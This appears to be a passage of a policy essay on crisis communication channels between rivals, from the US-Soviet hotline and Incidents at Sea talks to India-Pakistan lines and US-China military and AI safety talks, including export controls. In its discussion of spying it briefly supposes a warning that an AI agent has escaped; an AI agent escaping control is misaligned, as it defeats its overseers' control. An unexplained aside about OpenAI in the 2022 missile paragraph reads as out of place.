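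The hotline's first serious use came on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged about twenty messages in six days. Their lack of practice showed at once. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, recalled that American operators had asked their Soviet colleagues how to address Kosygin, and that Johnson's first message therefore went to "Comrade Kosygin". Dobrynin later told Thompson that the Russians had wondered whether Johnson was joking.

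The line was most useful on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. Johnson used it to tell Kosygin that American carrier aircraft were on their way to investigate. Soviet ships were shadowing the carriers, and Egypt had already accused American pilots of joining the Israeli attack. Without the message, Moscow would have had to guess why the aircraft were heading for the war zone, or wait for an explanation through the embassies. A wrong guess was unlikely to start a war, because the aircraft would soon have turned back, but Soviet commanders might have raised their alert level in the meantime.

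Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten action, "including military", unless Israel halted its advance into Syria. Johnson ordered the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast, and Israel stopped its advance that day.

During the next Arab-Israeli war, in October 1973, Leonid Brezhnev and Richard Nixon exchanged hotline messages about ceasefire violations. But on the night of 24 October, Brezhnev threatened in a letter to send troops to Egypt alone if the Americans would not join him. Dobrynin read the letter over the telephone to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, with whom he had dealt privately for more than four years. Brezhnev thus sent his most dangerous message through the channel that officials used regularly, although the hotline was available.

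The familiar channel was fast, but the Americans were still alarmed. Within hours Kissinger and his colleagues put American forces around the world on a higher alert, and Dobrynin did not receive the formal reply until early the next morning. The Soviet leaders' decision not to answer the alert did more to end the danger than any message. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the Politburo's meetings, described that decision in his memoir and wrote that the alert had puzzled the leaders.

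Both governments modernised the hotline under agreements of 1971, 1984 and 1988, according to Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963). The 1971 agreement added satellite circuits to a cable and radio link that accidents could interrupt.

### Yearly reviews between navies

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly cut across each other's bows, and aircraft made mock attacks on ships. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed in Moscow in May 1972, set rules for such encounters. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it also requires each side to give three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft, the navies to exchange information on incidents through their attachés, and delegations to meet every year to review how the rules have worked. The first of these meetings led to a 1973 protocol that also banned mock attacks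 on civilian ships.

The historian David Winkler has written the fullest account of the agreement. According to a review of his book from Air University, the US Air Force's academic centre, incidents declined dramatically in number and severity after 1972. John Lehman, the US navy secretary, said in 1985 that they were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Détente had ended by then, so friendlier relations in general cannot explain why the decline lasted.

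Incidents continued after the decline. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, another review of Winkler's work, counts more than 300 reportable incidents between 1972 and 2016, an average of about seven a year, involving the American navy and either the Soviet and Russian navy or the Chinese navy. We cannot tell from this figure how far the total fell, because nobody compiled a public list using the same definition for the years before 1972.

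The yearly review nearly lapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022) recounts that the office of the secretary of defense withheld approval for the 1980 meeting. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued that staying away might let the Soviets claim a breach and reopen the whole agreement. He added that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and the Americans had one to raise, an incident involving the landing ship *Harlan County*. Two weeks later the delegation was in Moscow, where it skipped the lavish parties.

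The agreement covered only the high seas, and it did not prevent Soviet warships from ramming two American ships in February 1988 that were asserting a right of passage through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea. Nineteen months later the two governments signed a common interpretation of the law on such passages. Their years of dealing with each other over similar questions probably made that text easier to write.

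Regular meetings also did not always stop behaviour that the rules covered. In April 2016, two Russian jets made low passes over the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016) reports that the Americans complained about such encounters at that June's review, yet two more American ships had close calls in the Mediterranean at about the same time. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* notes that Russian officials were then hinting that they wanted to update the agreement, and suggests that Washington may have missed the signal.

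Without the agreement there would probably have been more collisions and deaths. It is less likely that a war would have followed, since the superpowers had years of worse encounters before 1972 without fighting one.

### Treaty disputes and routine notices

The Standing Consultative Commission, which handled disputes over arms treaties, met in Geneva at least twice a year. Its members were diplomats, officers and technical experts, and they agreed to keep their proceedings private. A State Department report of 1978 describes several cases. In 1975 the Americans asked about Soviet air-defence radars that seemed to be tracking missiles during tests, which the treaty on missile defences forbade. The activity stopped within weeks. The Soviets objected to shelters that hid American missile silos from satellites, and the Americans eventually made the shelters smaller.

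In both cases the complaining side had seen something specific by satellite or other means, and the accused side could change its conduct without admitting wrongdoing. Without the commission, each government would probably have complained through ambassadors or in public, where backing down would have been harder.

The commission worked much less well over a large radar that American satellites found near Krasnoyarsk in 1983. Despite regular meetings, the Soviets insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and admitted only in 1989 that it violated the treaty. Moscow had little reason to give an honest answer until Gorbachev wanted a different relationship. The commission lost its purpose when the United States left the treaty in 2002.

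Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and opened them the following year. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. Their duty officers send each other notices in fixed formats around the clock and do not negotiate. NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026) quotes Matt Korda, of the Federation of American Scientists, as saying that the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notices over the fifteen years of New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons. That averages between four and five a day, though the rate was probably nearer six before Russia suspended its participation in February 2023.

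The centres are the best example of constant practice, but they have no record of managing a real crisis. Their value lies mostly in preventing alarms, and prevented alarms are hard to count. A radar operator who knows about a missile test in advance, for example, is less likely to raise an alarm. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* treats the centres and the hotline as a by-product of negotiation, in which talks open lines of communication and later agreements make them permanent.

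Governments can also use an existing centre for new subjects. In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use theirs for worrying cyber incidents, and on 31 October 2016 President Obama's officials sent a warning through it about Russian interference in the American election. They could rely on equipment and duty officers that were already in place. American officials reported no attack on the vote count, but Russia may never have planned one, so it is unknown whether the message influenced Moscow.

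### Able Archer 83

In November 1983, NATO headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons, in an exercise called Able Archer 83. In the script, fighting that starts in Yemen spreads until Soviet forces have taken Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway (Miles, 2021, *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*). Relations were already tense. A Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner that September, killing 269 people, and the Americans were about to deploy new missiles in western Europe.

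Some historians think that Soviet leaders feared NATO's 1983 exercise Able Archer was cover for a real attack. The strongest official support for this view comes from a secret report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, secured its release after a twelve-year effort. History News Network's *The 1983 War Scare Declassified. Reagan was really scared* quotes the board's finding that Washington might have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The board also praised Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, who saw signs of a Soviet alert during the exercise and advised against matching it.

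The historian Simon Miles disputes nearly all of this. In his longer article, *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he uses records from Warsaw Pact countries to argue that their observers watched the exercise calmly and that Project RYaN, the Soviet intelligence programme that supposedly raised the alarm, was nowhere near operational. The CIA had also played down the danger in 1984. Even simple facts, such as the exercise's dates, were long uncertain. A letter to the journal *Survival*, reprinted in the National Security Archive's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017), corrects one scholar's dates based on an American after-action report.

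Miles has the better evidence on what the Warsaw Pact's intelligence services reported, while the board had access to American intelligence that is still partly secret. Neither source establishes what the ailing Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and his closest colleagues believed. A serious local alert seems more likely than a Soviet decision to prepare for a first strike.

In November 1983 the superpowers had a hotline, embassies, the Standing Consultative Commission, yearly naval reviews and arms talks in Geneva. No one is known to have used any of them to ask about the exercise or explain it. If Miles is right, there was no dangerous misreading to correct. If the board is right, all these channels failed because a government that fears a surprise attack is unlikely to ask the suspected attacker whether it is coming, and Washington could not correct a fear it did not know about. Much of what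 Western leaders later learned about Soviet anxiety came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain.

Routine notice fits this problem better, because the worried side does not have to ask for it. In 1989 the two governments agreed to announce one large exercise of their strategic forces each year. But the agreement applied to exercises with heavy bombers, so it would probably not have covered a headquarters exercise like Able Archer.

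### What still operates between Washington and Moscow in 2026

New START, the last remaining treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. Much of the contact it required had already stopped. PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty* reports that inspections ended in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and that Putin suspended Russian participation in 2023 over Western support for Ukraine. As of September 2025, Washington and Moscow had held no dialogue on strategic weapons since January 2022, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *After the NEW START Treaty* (2025).

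Notices of missile launches have continued since New START expired because a separate 1988 agreement requires them. Russia tested its Sarmat intercontinental missile on 12 May 2026, three months after the treaty's expiry. Vedomosti's *Песков: Россия уведомила США об испытаниях «Сармата»* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, quotes the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, as answering "of course" when reporters asked whether Moscow had warned other countries, and names the United States among the recipients. Brasil 247's *Putin anuncia teste com o "míssil mais poderoso do mundo"*, which relays the Russian state agency TASS, describes the procedure through the risk reduction centre as automatic. Both accounts depend on the Kremlin's word, but Washington could easily have contradicted a false claim.

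The two militaries also kept an emergency line open while high-level contact was suspended. The United States broke off that contact just before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and agreed to restore it on the day New START expired, as The Straits Times' *US, Russia to re-establish military-to-military talks* reports. Kevin Ryan, a retired American general, predicts in *The U.S. and Russian Militaries Are Talking Again* (2026) that the restored contact will help less than people hope but will still be better than silence. In November, the American commander in Europe, Alexus Grynkewich, told reporters he expected further progress on military questions at talks in Abu Dhabi, according to Vedomosti.

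The leaders' hotline still exists, although Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in November 2024 that it was not in use. Putin and Trump have spoken by telephone several times since. Neither navy seems to have publicly reported a yearly review under the Incidents at Sea Agreement since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019) described an earlier review as a professional discussion of the past year's encounters between ships and aircraft.

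Broader talks have barely begun. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), published half a year after the treaty ended, reports that Moscow offered to keep its limits and that Washington declined dialogue in the circumstances. Then, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

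### India and Pakistan: a list every New Year's Day

India and Pakistan have fought several wars, and both have nuclear weapons. On 31 December 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations and to exchange lists of those sites every 1 January. According to *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), a Pakistani official hands a list to an Indian diplomat in Islamabad while an Indian official hands one to a Pakistani diplomat in New Delhi.

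India and Pakistan exchanged lists of their nuclear installations on 1 January 2026 for the 35th consecutive time, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). They therefore exchanged lists in 2000, months after the fighting in Kargil, and in 2002, when about a million soldiers faced each other across the border. They also did so in 2009, weeks after gunmen from Pakistan killed more than 160 people in Mumbai, and again after the fighting of May 2025.

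Neither government publishes its list, so outsiders cannot tell whether the lists are complete. Satellites would reveal many of the sites anyway, so the lists may have little effect on targeting, and nobody can show that either air force would have bombed a reactor without the agreement. But a pilot who hits a listed site cannot claim that his government didn't know what it was. In May 2025 rumours spread that India had struck nuclear stores under Pakistan's Kirana Hills. India's air force denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no release of radiation.

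The fixed date is also an occasion for other business. Rediff's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* (2026) reports that on the same day in 2026, India asked for access to 35 civilian prisoners and fishermen it believed were in Pakistani custody.

### The call of 10 May 2025

The two armies have a more active channel. Each has a director general of military operations, a senior general who oversees its fighting forces. A telephone line set up after the 1971 war connects their offices, and their staffs normally talk every week. In February 2021 the two directors used this channel to renew a ceasefire along the line that divides Kashmir, and it largely held for four years.

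On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in the part of Kashmir that India governs. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck what it called terrorist camps inside Pakistan. India's director general of military operations, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, later said he had tried to reach his counterpart to explain the strikes, but the Pakistani side had brusquely refused and promised a severe response. Four days of air strikes, drone attacks and missile fire followed. The two directors' weekly calls had not prevented the fighting or slowed its first days.

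At 3.35 pm Indian time on 10 May, the Pakistani director, Major General Kashif Abdullah, called Ghai. They agreed to stop all firing on land, at sea and in the air from 5 pm. Each side accused the other of violations that night, but the ceasefire took hold, and the two generals spoke again on 12 May.

The governments involved disagree about who brought about the ceasefire. Trump announced it before either India or Pakistan did, and said the United States had mediated through a long night of talks. Marco Rubio, his secretary of state, said that he and Vice-President JD Vance had spoken to leaders on both sides. Pakistan's prime minister publicly thanked Trump. India denies that there was any mediation. Its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said in June that Pakistan had asked for the ceasefire and that the two armies had settled it directly. Pakistan's military denies having asked for it.

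Each government had a reason for its version, since India has long rejected outside mediation over Kashmir and Pakistan has long sought it. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because American pressure could have persuaded one or both governments to stop, and the generals could then have arranged the ceasefire. All sides agree that the call took place. Without the line, Rubio would have had to relay times and places between two armies that were still firing, and each would have had to trust his account of what the other had accepted. A ceasefire would probably have come anyway, but later and with more confusion about when it began.

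An accident three years earlier is a reason not to rely on the line. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile, which flew more than a hundred kilometres into Pakistan before crashing. It carried no warhead, and nobody died. Pakistan's military described the intrusion publicly the next day, and India did not acknowledge the accident until the day after that. Pakistani officials complained that India had not used the hotline. The line existed for just this sort of event, yet India did not call, despite weekly practice. India may have been embarrassed, or its officers may have needed time to find out what had happened, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

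### What most of the lasting channels had in common

Practice made these channels faster and reduced small errors, but it did little to make governments honest or willing to call. Four of the six channels in the table share a narrow scope, professional counterparts, a fixed routine and little publicity. The leaders' hotline doesn't fit this pattern but has outlasted them all, perhaps because it needs no meetings that an angry government could cancel. The Standing Consultative Commission fits the pattern only partly.

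| Channel | Scope | Counterparts | Fixed routine | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea, from 1972 | Conduct of ships and aircraft | Naval officers | Yearly review | Short statements |
| Risk Reduction Centers, from 1988 | Notices in set formats | Duty officers | Round the clock | Almost none |
| India-Pakistan nuclear lists, from 1992 | Location of nuclear sites | Diplomats | 1 January | One announcement, lists secret |
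| India-Pakistan military line, from the 1970s | Military operations | Army officers | Weekly | Usually none |
| Leaders' hotline, from 1963 | Any emergency | Heads of government | Hourly tests by operators only | High when used |
| Standing Consultative Commission, 1972–2002 | Disputes over arms treaties | Diplomats, officers, experts | At least twice a year | Little at first |

The narrow scope of these channels protected them from wider disputes, since a quarrel over Afghanistan or Kashmir gave neither side a reason to want more collisions at sea or a bombed reactor. It also left related dangers uncovered, as the ramming off Crimea showed. The professionals on each side had a direct interest in the outcome. Naval officers, for example, negotiated rules that protected their own crews, and they could judge whether a complaint about a close pass was reasonable.

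Anger is enough to prevent a meeting that needs an invitation, but when the date is already fixed, someone has to cancel and answer for the consequences. Cifrino won his argument in 1980 on this point. Low publicity also made it easier to go ahead, since a government that meets its rival quietly does not appear to reward it. The American delegation that went to Moscow that year avoided the parties for this reason. The Standing Consultative Commission lost part of this advantage in the 1980s, when President Reagan's administration began to publish its accusations of Soviet cheating.

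The US-Chinese AI dialogue has so far fitted this pattern poorly, because it covers a whole technology and its meetings are scheduled around summits. The incident channel could be closer to the older model if duty officers ran it and had routine messages to send every week. These features do not guarantee that a channel will last. The US-Chinese military maritime talks had most of them, but Beijing still suspended the talks in 2022.

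## Channels that were cut or went unanswered, and the question of linkage

Like the US-Chinese maritime talks, other channels between Washington and Beijing and between the two Koreas have closed or gone unanswered at tense moments. These cases are the main evidence against the claim that rivals with a record of contact handle crises better, since a channel cannot help while one side refuses to use it.

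### The collision near Hainan, 2001

On the morning of 1 April 2001 a Chinese navy fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance aircraft about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 landed at a Chinese air base, and China held its 24 crew members for eleven days.

Joseph Prueher, then the American ambassador in Beijing, recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* (2026) that the foreign ministry was not accepting his embassy's calls. The ministry summoned him at about nine that evening, nearly twelve hours after the collision. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) cites a senior State Department official who said that Beijing at first did not respond to high-level American approaches. According to Time's *Regret May Not Be Good Enough*, even Colin Powell, the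 secretary of state, had trouble reaching anyone important.

Prueher thinks Chinese officials wanted to agree on a position before speaking to anyone. By the time he arrived, the ministry had chosen a negotiator and prepared three accusations and two demands. Mulvenon, in *Civil-Military Relations and the EP-3 Crisis*, writes that most analysts believed the army controlled what the leadership knew about the collision, which limited what the diplomats could do. If those analysts were right, faster phone contact would have made little difference, because whoever answered would have had only the army's version.

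The two militaries had signed their maritime agreement in 1998, three years before the collision. American officials had protested for months about dangerous interceptions, and Tang Jiaxuan, then China's foreign minister, wrote in his memoirs that Beijing had repeatedly complained about the reconnaissance flights. Neither side changed its conduct. During the standoff the Pentagon suggested the agreement as a basis for discussing the collision, but nobody seems to have used it to manage the crisis in its first hours.

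Personal contacts were more useful. When Prueher suspected that the foreign ministry was not passing on his views correctly, he turned to two men close to President Jiang Zemin with whom he had earlier had tea. Powell wrote on 4 April to Vice-Premier Qian Qichen, whom he had met in Washington less than two weeks before, and the Congressional Research Service describes the letter as an apparent turning point. After two days of arguing about fault, Prueher dropped the subject, and he eventually signed a letter that expressed sorrow for the pilot's death and for the landing without clearance but accepted no blame for the collision. Personal ties were only part of the reason for the settlement, since Prueher also credits China's hopes of hosting the Olympics and joining the World Trade Organization.

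### Contact withdrawn over Taiwan and a balloon, 2022–2024

The American and Chinese defence ministries set up a direct telephone link in 2008, but it works only if the other side agrees to take the call. Kurt Campbell, then President Biden's coordinator for the Indo-Pacific, said in 2021 that when Americans tried a hotline to Beijing, it rang for hours in an empty room.

Pelosi visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. Two days later China cancelled talks between regional commanders, the yearly defence policy talks and the maritime meetings. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs and several kinds of law enforcement. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report, says Beijing suspended the hotline too, although China's published list of measures did not mention it.

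Xi had warned Biden about Taiwan by telephone on 28 July, and Biden had said publicly that the American military thought the visit was a bad idea, so a lack of communication did not cause this break. But a president cannot order the Speaker to stay at home. Beijing responded to the trip by cutting off contact with the same officers who had doubts about it.

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said it was for spying, while Beijing called it a civilian airship blown off course. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China refused the call. Its defence ministry later said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Washington had also withheld contact the day before the shooting, when Antony Blinken, the secretary of state,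 postponed a visit to Beijing because of the balloon.

Li Shangfu, who replaced Wei, refused to meet Austin in Singapore that June, at least partly because the United States had kept him under sanctions since 2018 for buying Russian weapons.

At Woodside in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contact, which resumed in stages. Defence policy talks restarted in January 2024, maritime meetings in April and calls between regional commanders only in September. Meanwhile, other contact broke down. Officials had held a round of talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China suspended the talks in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. In November 2024, within a week of the Lima statement on AI and nuclear weapons, the Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, declined to meet Austin in Laos, again over Taiwan.

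### The military memorandum of 2026

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). A working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, its fourth meeting according to China's defence ministry. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which carries the Pentagon's account, names the lead officials as a Pentagon director for the region and a Chinese senior colonel, neither of whom could commit a head of state in an emergency.

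By early December the two sides had not announced signing the memorandum. The delay seems to come from Washington this time. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, citing the South China Morning Post's sources, reports that Beijing is keen, but that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about how much the memorandum should cover. It also cites experts who think the existing arrangements are suited to handling a collision at sea or in the air, but not a confrontation over Taiwan or nuclear weapons.

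Other military contact has grown. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that regional commanders have met again after a two-year freeze. All this has happened while the presidents have been on good terms, so it cannot show whether the channels would survive another visit like Pelosi's.

### The lines between the two Koreas

North and South Korea opened their first direct telephone line in 1971, and later added lines between their armed forces and their leaders' offices. When the main lines work, officials normally call each other every morning and afternoon. This gives them far more practice than most rivals get, but North Korea has cut or stopped answering the lines at least half a dozen times since 1976.

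In June 2020 North Korea cut its hotlines with the South because activists there had sent propaganda leaflets over the border, and a week later it blew up the two governments' liaison office. It restored the lines in July 2021, stopped answering two weeks later over an American and South Korean military exercise, and resumed in October. In April 2023 it stopped answering again.

The 2020 cut may have led to a death. That September, North Korean troops found a South Korean fisheries official drifting in their waters and shot him some hours later. South Korean forces knew the North had found him but had no military line to ask for his return. The North Koreans might have ignored such a request anyway. Three days after the shooting, the South received an apology from Kim Jong Un, apparently through a channel between the two intelligence services, so the North could still communicate when it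 wanted to.

North Korea has used a separate line to the American-led United Nations Command. In October 2024, when it was not answering the South's calls, it notified American forces of construction work near the border to avoid a misunderstanding.

| Occasion | What closed | For how long | Contact that continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hainan collision, 2001 | Embassy's calls to the foreign ministry | About 12 hours | Talks in person from the first evening |
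| Pelosi's visit, 2022 | Defence policy, maritime and commanders' talks | 17 to 25 months | Presidents, embassies |
| Balloon, 2023 | Calls between defence ministers | 14 months | Top diplomats, who met two weeks later |
| Arms sales to Taiwan, 2024 | Nuclear arms-control talks | Past the end of Biden's term | Presidents, maritime talks |
| Leaflets, 2020 | Official lines between the Koreas | 13 months | Intelligence services, at least once |

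### Why a government leaves the telephone unanswered

Every closure in the table was partial. A government that kept some contact was still willing to communicate, so it probably closed the other channels for a purpose. Often that purpose was punishment. Refusing calls is easy, and a government can resume them whenever it likes. The other side notices at once, especially if the two normally speak twice a day. The refusal hurts only a rival that wants to talk, so a government that keeps stressing how badly it needs a line gives its rival more reason to cut it.

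Either side can withdraw cooperation over an unrelated dispute, which complicates the theory of reciprocity. According to the theory, lasting contact encourages restraint by giving each side more cooperation to lose.

In other cases nobody has the authority to answer. The silence of 2001 lasted half a day and ended once officials had agreed on a position, which fits this explanation better than punishment. The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, directs China's military operations. China's defence minister, unlike the American one, does not, so a minister who took an urgent call could promise little. The Asia Society warns of a similar weakness in the AI dialogue, arguing that the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can assess models and authorise follow-up.

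Chinese officials also fear that safety arrangements would license the conduct they object to. Beijing wants American reconnaissance flights near its coast to stop, and making them safer would remove one reason to stop them. Chinese experts have compared such agreements to seat belts that encourage a speeding driver. Li Shangfu said in Singapore in 2023 that the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away.

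The seat-belt argument holds only if an agreement leads to enough extra missions to outweigh the added safety. If an agreement made each close encounter 40 percent less dangerous and the Americans then flew 50 percent more missions, the total danger would still fall to 90 percent of its former level (0.6 × 1.5). It would rise only if the number of missions grew by more than two thirds. Tang complains that the United States has flown such missions ever since the founding of the People's Republic, long before the two militaries had any rules, so it seems unlikely that rules would cause such a large increase. But this answers only the worry about safety. China would still have accepted flights that it wants to end, and better communication cannot remove that disagreement.

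These motives need different remedies. Governments can solve the problem of authority in advance by naming duty officers and telling them what they may say. They could ease the fear that regulating an activity licenses it by stating in the agreement that it does not approve the activity. No procedure can make a government answer the telephone if it is staying silent to send a signal.

### Linkage and insulation

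Linkage makes contact or cooperation on one subject depend on conduct in another. Beijing linked military talks to Taiwan in 2022. Insulation keeps contact or cooperation on one subject going whatever happens in the other.

A respectable argument for linkage is that a rival that would lose cooperation on several subjects has more reason to keep its word on each. In the repeated game described earlier, a side that thinks an open race would do it little harm keeps a deal on testing models only if the yearly risk that the deal collapses is below 16 percent. If cheating also cost that side cooperation on trade, so that its payoff after a breach fell from 2.5 to 1, the limit would rise to 47 percent.

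But each subject linked to an AI deal adds another way for the deal to collapse. Suppose the deal alone has a 10 percent chance of collapsing each year, and each linked subject adds an independent 20 percent risk. Linking two subjects raises the total risk to about 42 percent. Linking three raises it to about 54 percent, so a deal that would probably have survived the year on its own is now more likely than not to collapse. These figures are invented, but Taiwan, trade and chips give the United States and China at least three subjects they could link.

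### The chip rules of 16 November 2026

American export controls had long barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but not from renting them in other countries' data centres. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap.

According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence for chips it knows will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China or certain other countries more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Developers use far more chips than that to train a frontier model. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion.

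Domestic politics partly explains the timing. The Commerce Department was under attack for failing to stop chip smuggling, and Jensen Huang had just resigned as head of Nvidia over his ties to a Chinese executive. However, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or imposes technology restrictions shortly before meeting Chinese leaders.

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the export rule and directed the work on it. The Treasury also leads the American side of the AI dialogue, so Chinese officials discuss AI safety with a department that helped restrict their companies' computing power. This makes it hard for either side to treat AI safety and export controls as separate subjects.

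Beijing objected the next day. Its commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction", called for consultation and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* quotes the foreign ministry calling the rule "economic coercion". But China did not cancel the summit, and its navy opened three days of maritime talks with the Americans in Shanghai on 18 November.

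Beijing had been less patient in August, when it responded immediately to other American restrictions. It tightened controls on exports of drones and drone parts to the United States and put several American organisations on a countermeasures list, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026). Even then it retaliated through trade, and the presidents met as planned the following month.

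The contrast with 2022 may mean that Beijing has begun to keep other disputes from disrupting military contact. It may equally mean that Beijing cares less about chips than about Taiwan, or that Xi needed Trump's goodwill at the time. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, favours the last explanation. She thinks Chinese officials blame the new curbs on divisions within the administration, so they want to stay close to Trump. If she is right, the talks were safe only as long as he looked like the best hope of avoiding further controls. Neither government has blamed the rule for the apparent lack of a separate AI session that month.

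### Should chip controls be part of the bargain?

Chris McGuire, who led American policy on China and AI under Biden, wants talks limited to safety while Washington tightens its controls as far as it can. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he estimates that China is eight months behind the United States in AI and that stricter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He expects Beijing to negotiate seriously only when it fears American models and doubts that it can catch up. He argues that loosening the controls would make American security depend on Chinese goodwill, and that the only other option is to wait for a disaster frightening enough to change Beijing's mind.

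McGuire keeps chips off the agenda, but his strategy is a form of linkage, since it uses the controls to change how China behaves in the talks. Whether the pressure would work is uncertain. In his favor, the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement and the test ban in 1963, when it was well behind in nuclear weapons. But it accepted limits on its missiles only in 1972, after it had nearly caught up. A Chinese government facing a widening gap might likewise concentrate on catching up. In the laboratory race described earlier, players who fell behind also took more risks.

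Paul Triolo says in Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* that publicly describing Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes will make technical talks harder. Sebastian Mallaby, a writer at the Council on Foreign Relations, goes further and would consider relaxing chip export controls in return for a safety pact, since they have not stopped China from building powerful AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) rejects any such exchange of chips for safety. Another practical weakness of Mallaby's trade is that Beijing could quietly drop a safety commitment that nobody can verify, after Washington had delivered chips it could not easily take back.

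Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, would keep export controls out of the safety talks. In return, they say, Washington should not use the talks to hold back Chinese models, for instance by pressing Chinese companies to stop releasing them for anyone to download. They want officials to compare tests and safeguards without bargaining over them, so that neither side's precautions depend on the other's. A dispute over chips could then do less damage, because neither government would have made a concession that it could take back in protest. The drawback is that neither side could use the talks to get the other to do anything it does not already want to do.

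Their condition addresses a real suspicion that safety talks could become another way to contain China's technology. A column reposted by Jewish World Review cites a social media account linked to Chinese state television that gave this warning. New controls issued days before a meeting make the warning more believable.

Xiao proposes that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, though they could still impose them at other times. This restricts governments little if meetings are rare, but more as meetings become frequent. A month's pause before each of the four meetings that Trump and Xi planned for 2026 would have ruled out new controls for a third of the year, and the same pause before monthly working sessions would rule them out all year. The rule is practical only if the pause lasts days, or covers only summits. Promising the other side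 advance notice might achieve nearly as much, although notice of a chip rule would also give companies time to stock up.

### Delay, spying and reluctance to offend

Critics of lasting contact say a rival can use it to gain time. McGuire believes Beijing sees safety talks as a way to obtain technology while it catches up, and he points to Chinese complaints in Geneva about export controls. But talks give a rival more time only if the other side holds back during them, and Washington kept tightening its controls under both Biden and Trump. The danger is greater if officials agree to freeze new measures to keep the talks going, as a long version of Xiao's pause would require.

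Spying is a more specific risk. Officials who explain which dangers they test for, and why, may reveal what their own unreleased models can do. A delegation can also study the other side's experts for possible recruits. A warning that an AI agent has escaped need contain only the time, the systems affected and the steps taken to stop it, while a discussion of how to test models for help with biological weapons could reveal much more. Both sides can learn from such meetings, so the side that is ahead has the most to lose. Refusing to talk does not protect secrets in a crisis. In 2001 China had the EP-3 itself to examine, and American observers worried about what Chinese engineers would learn.

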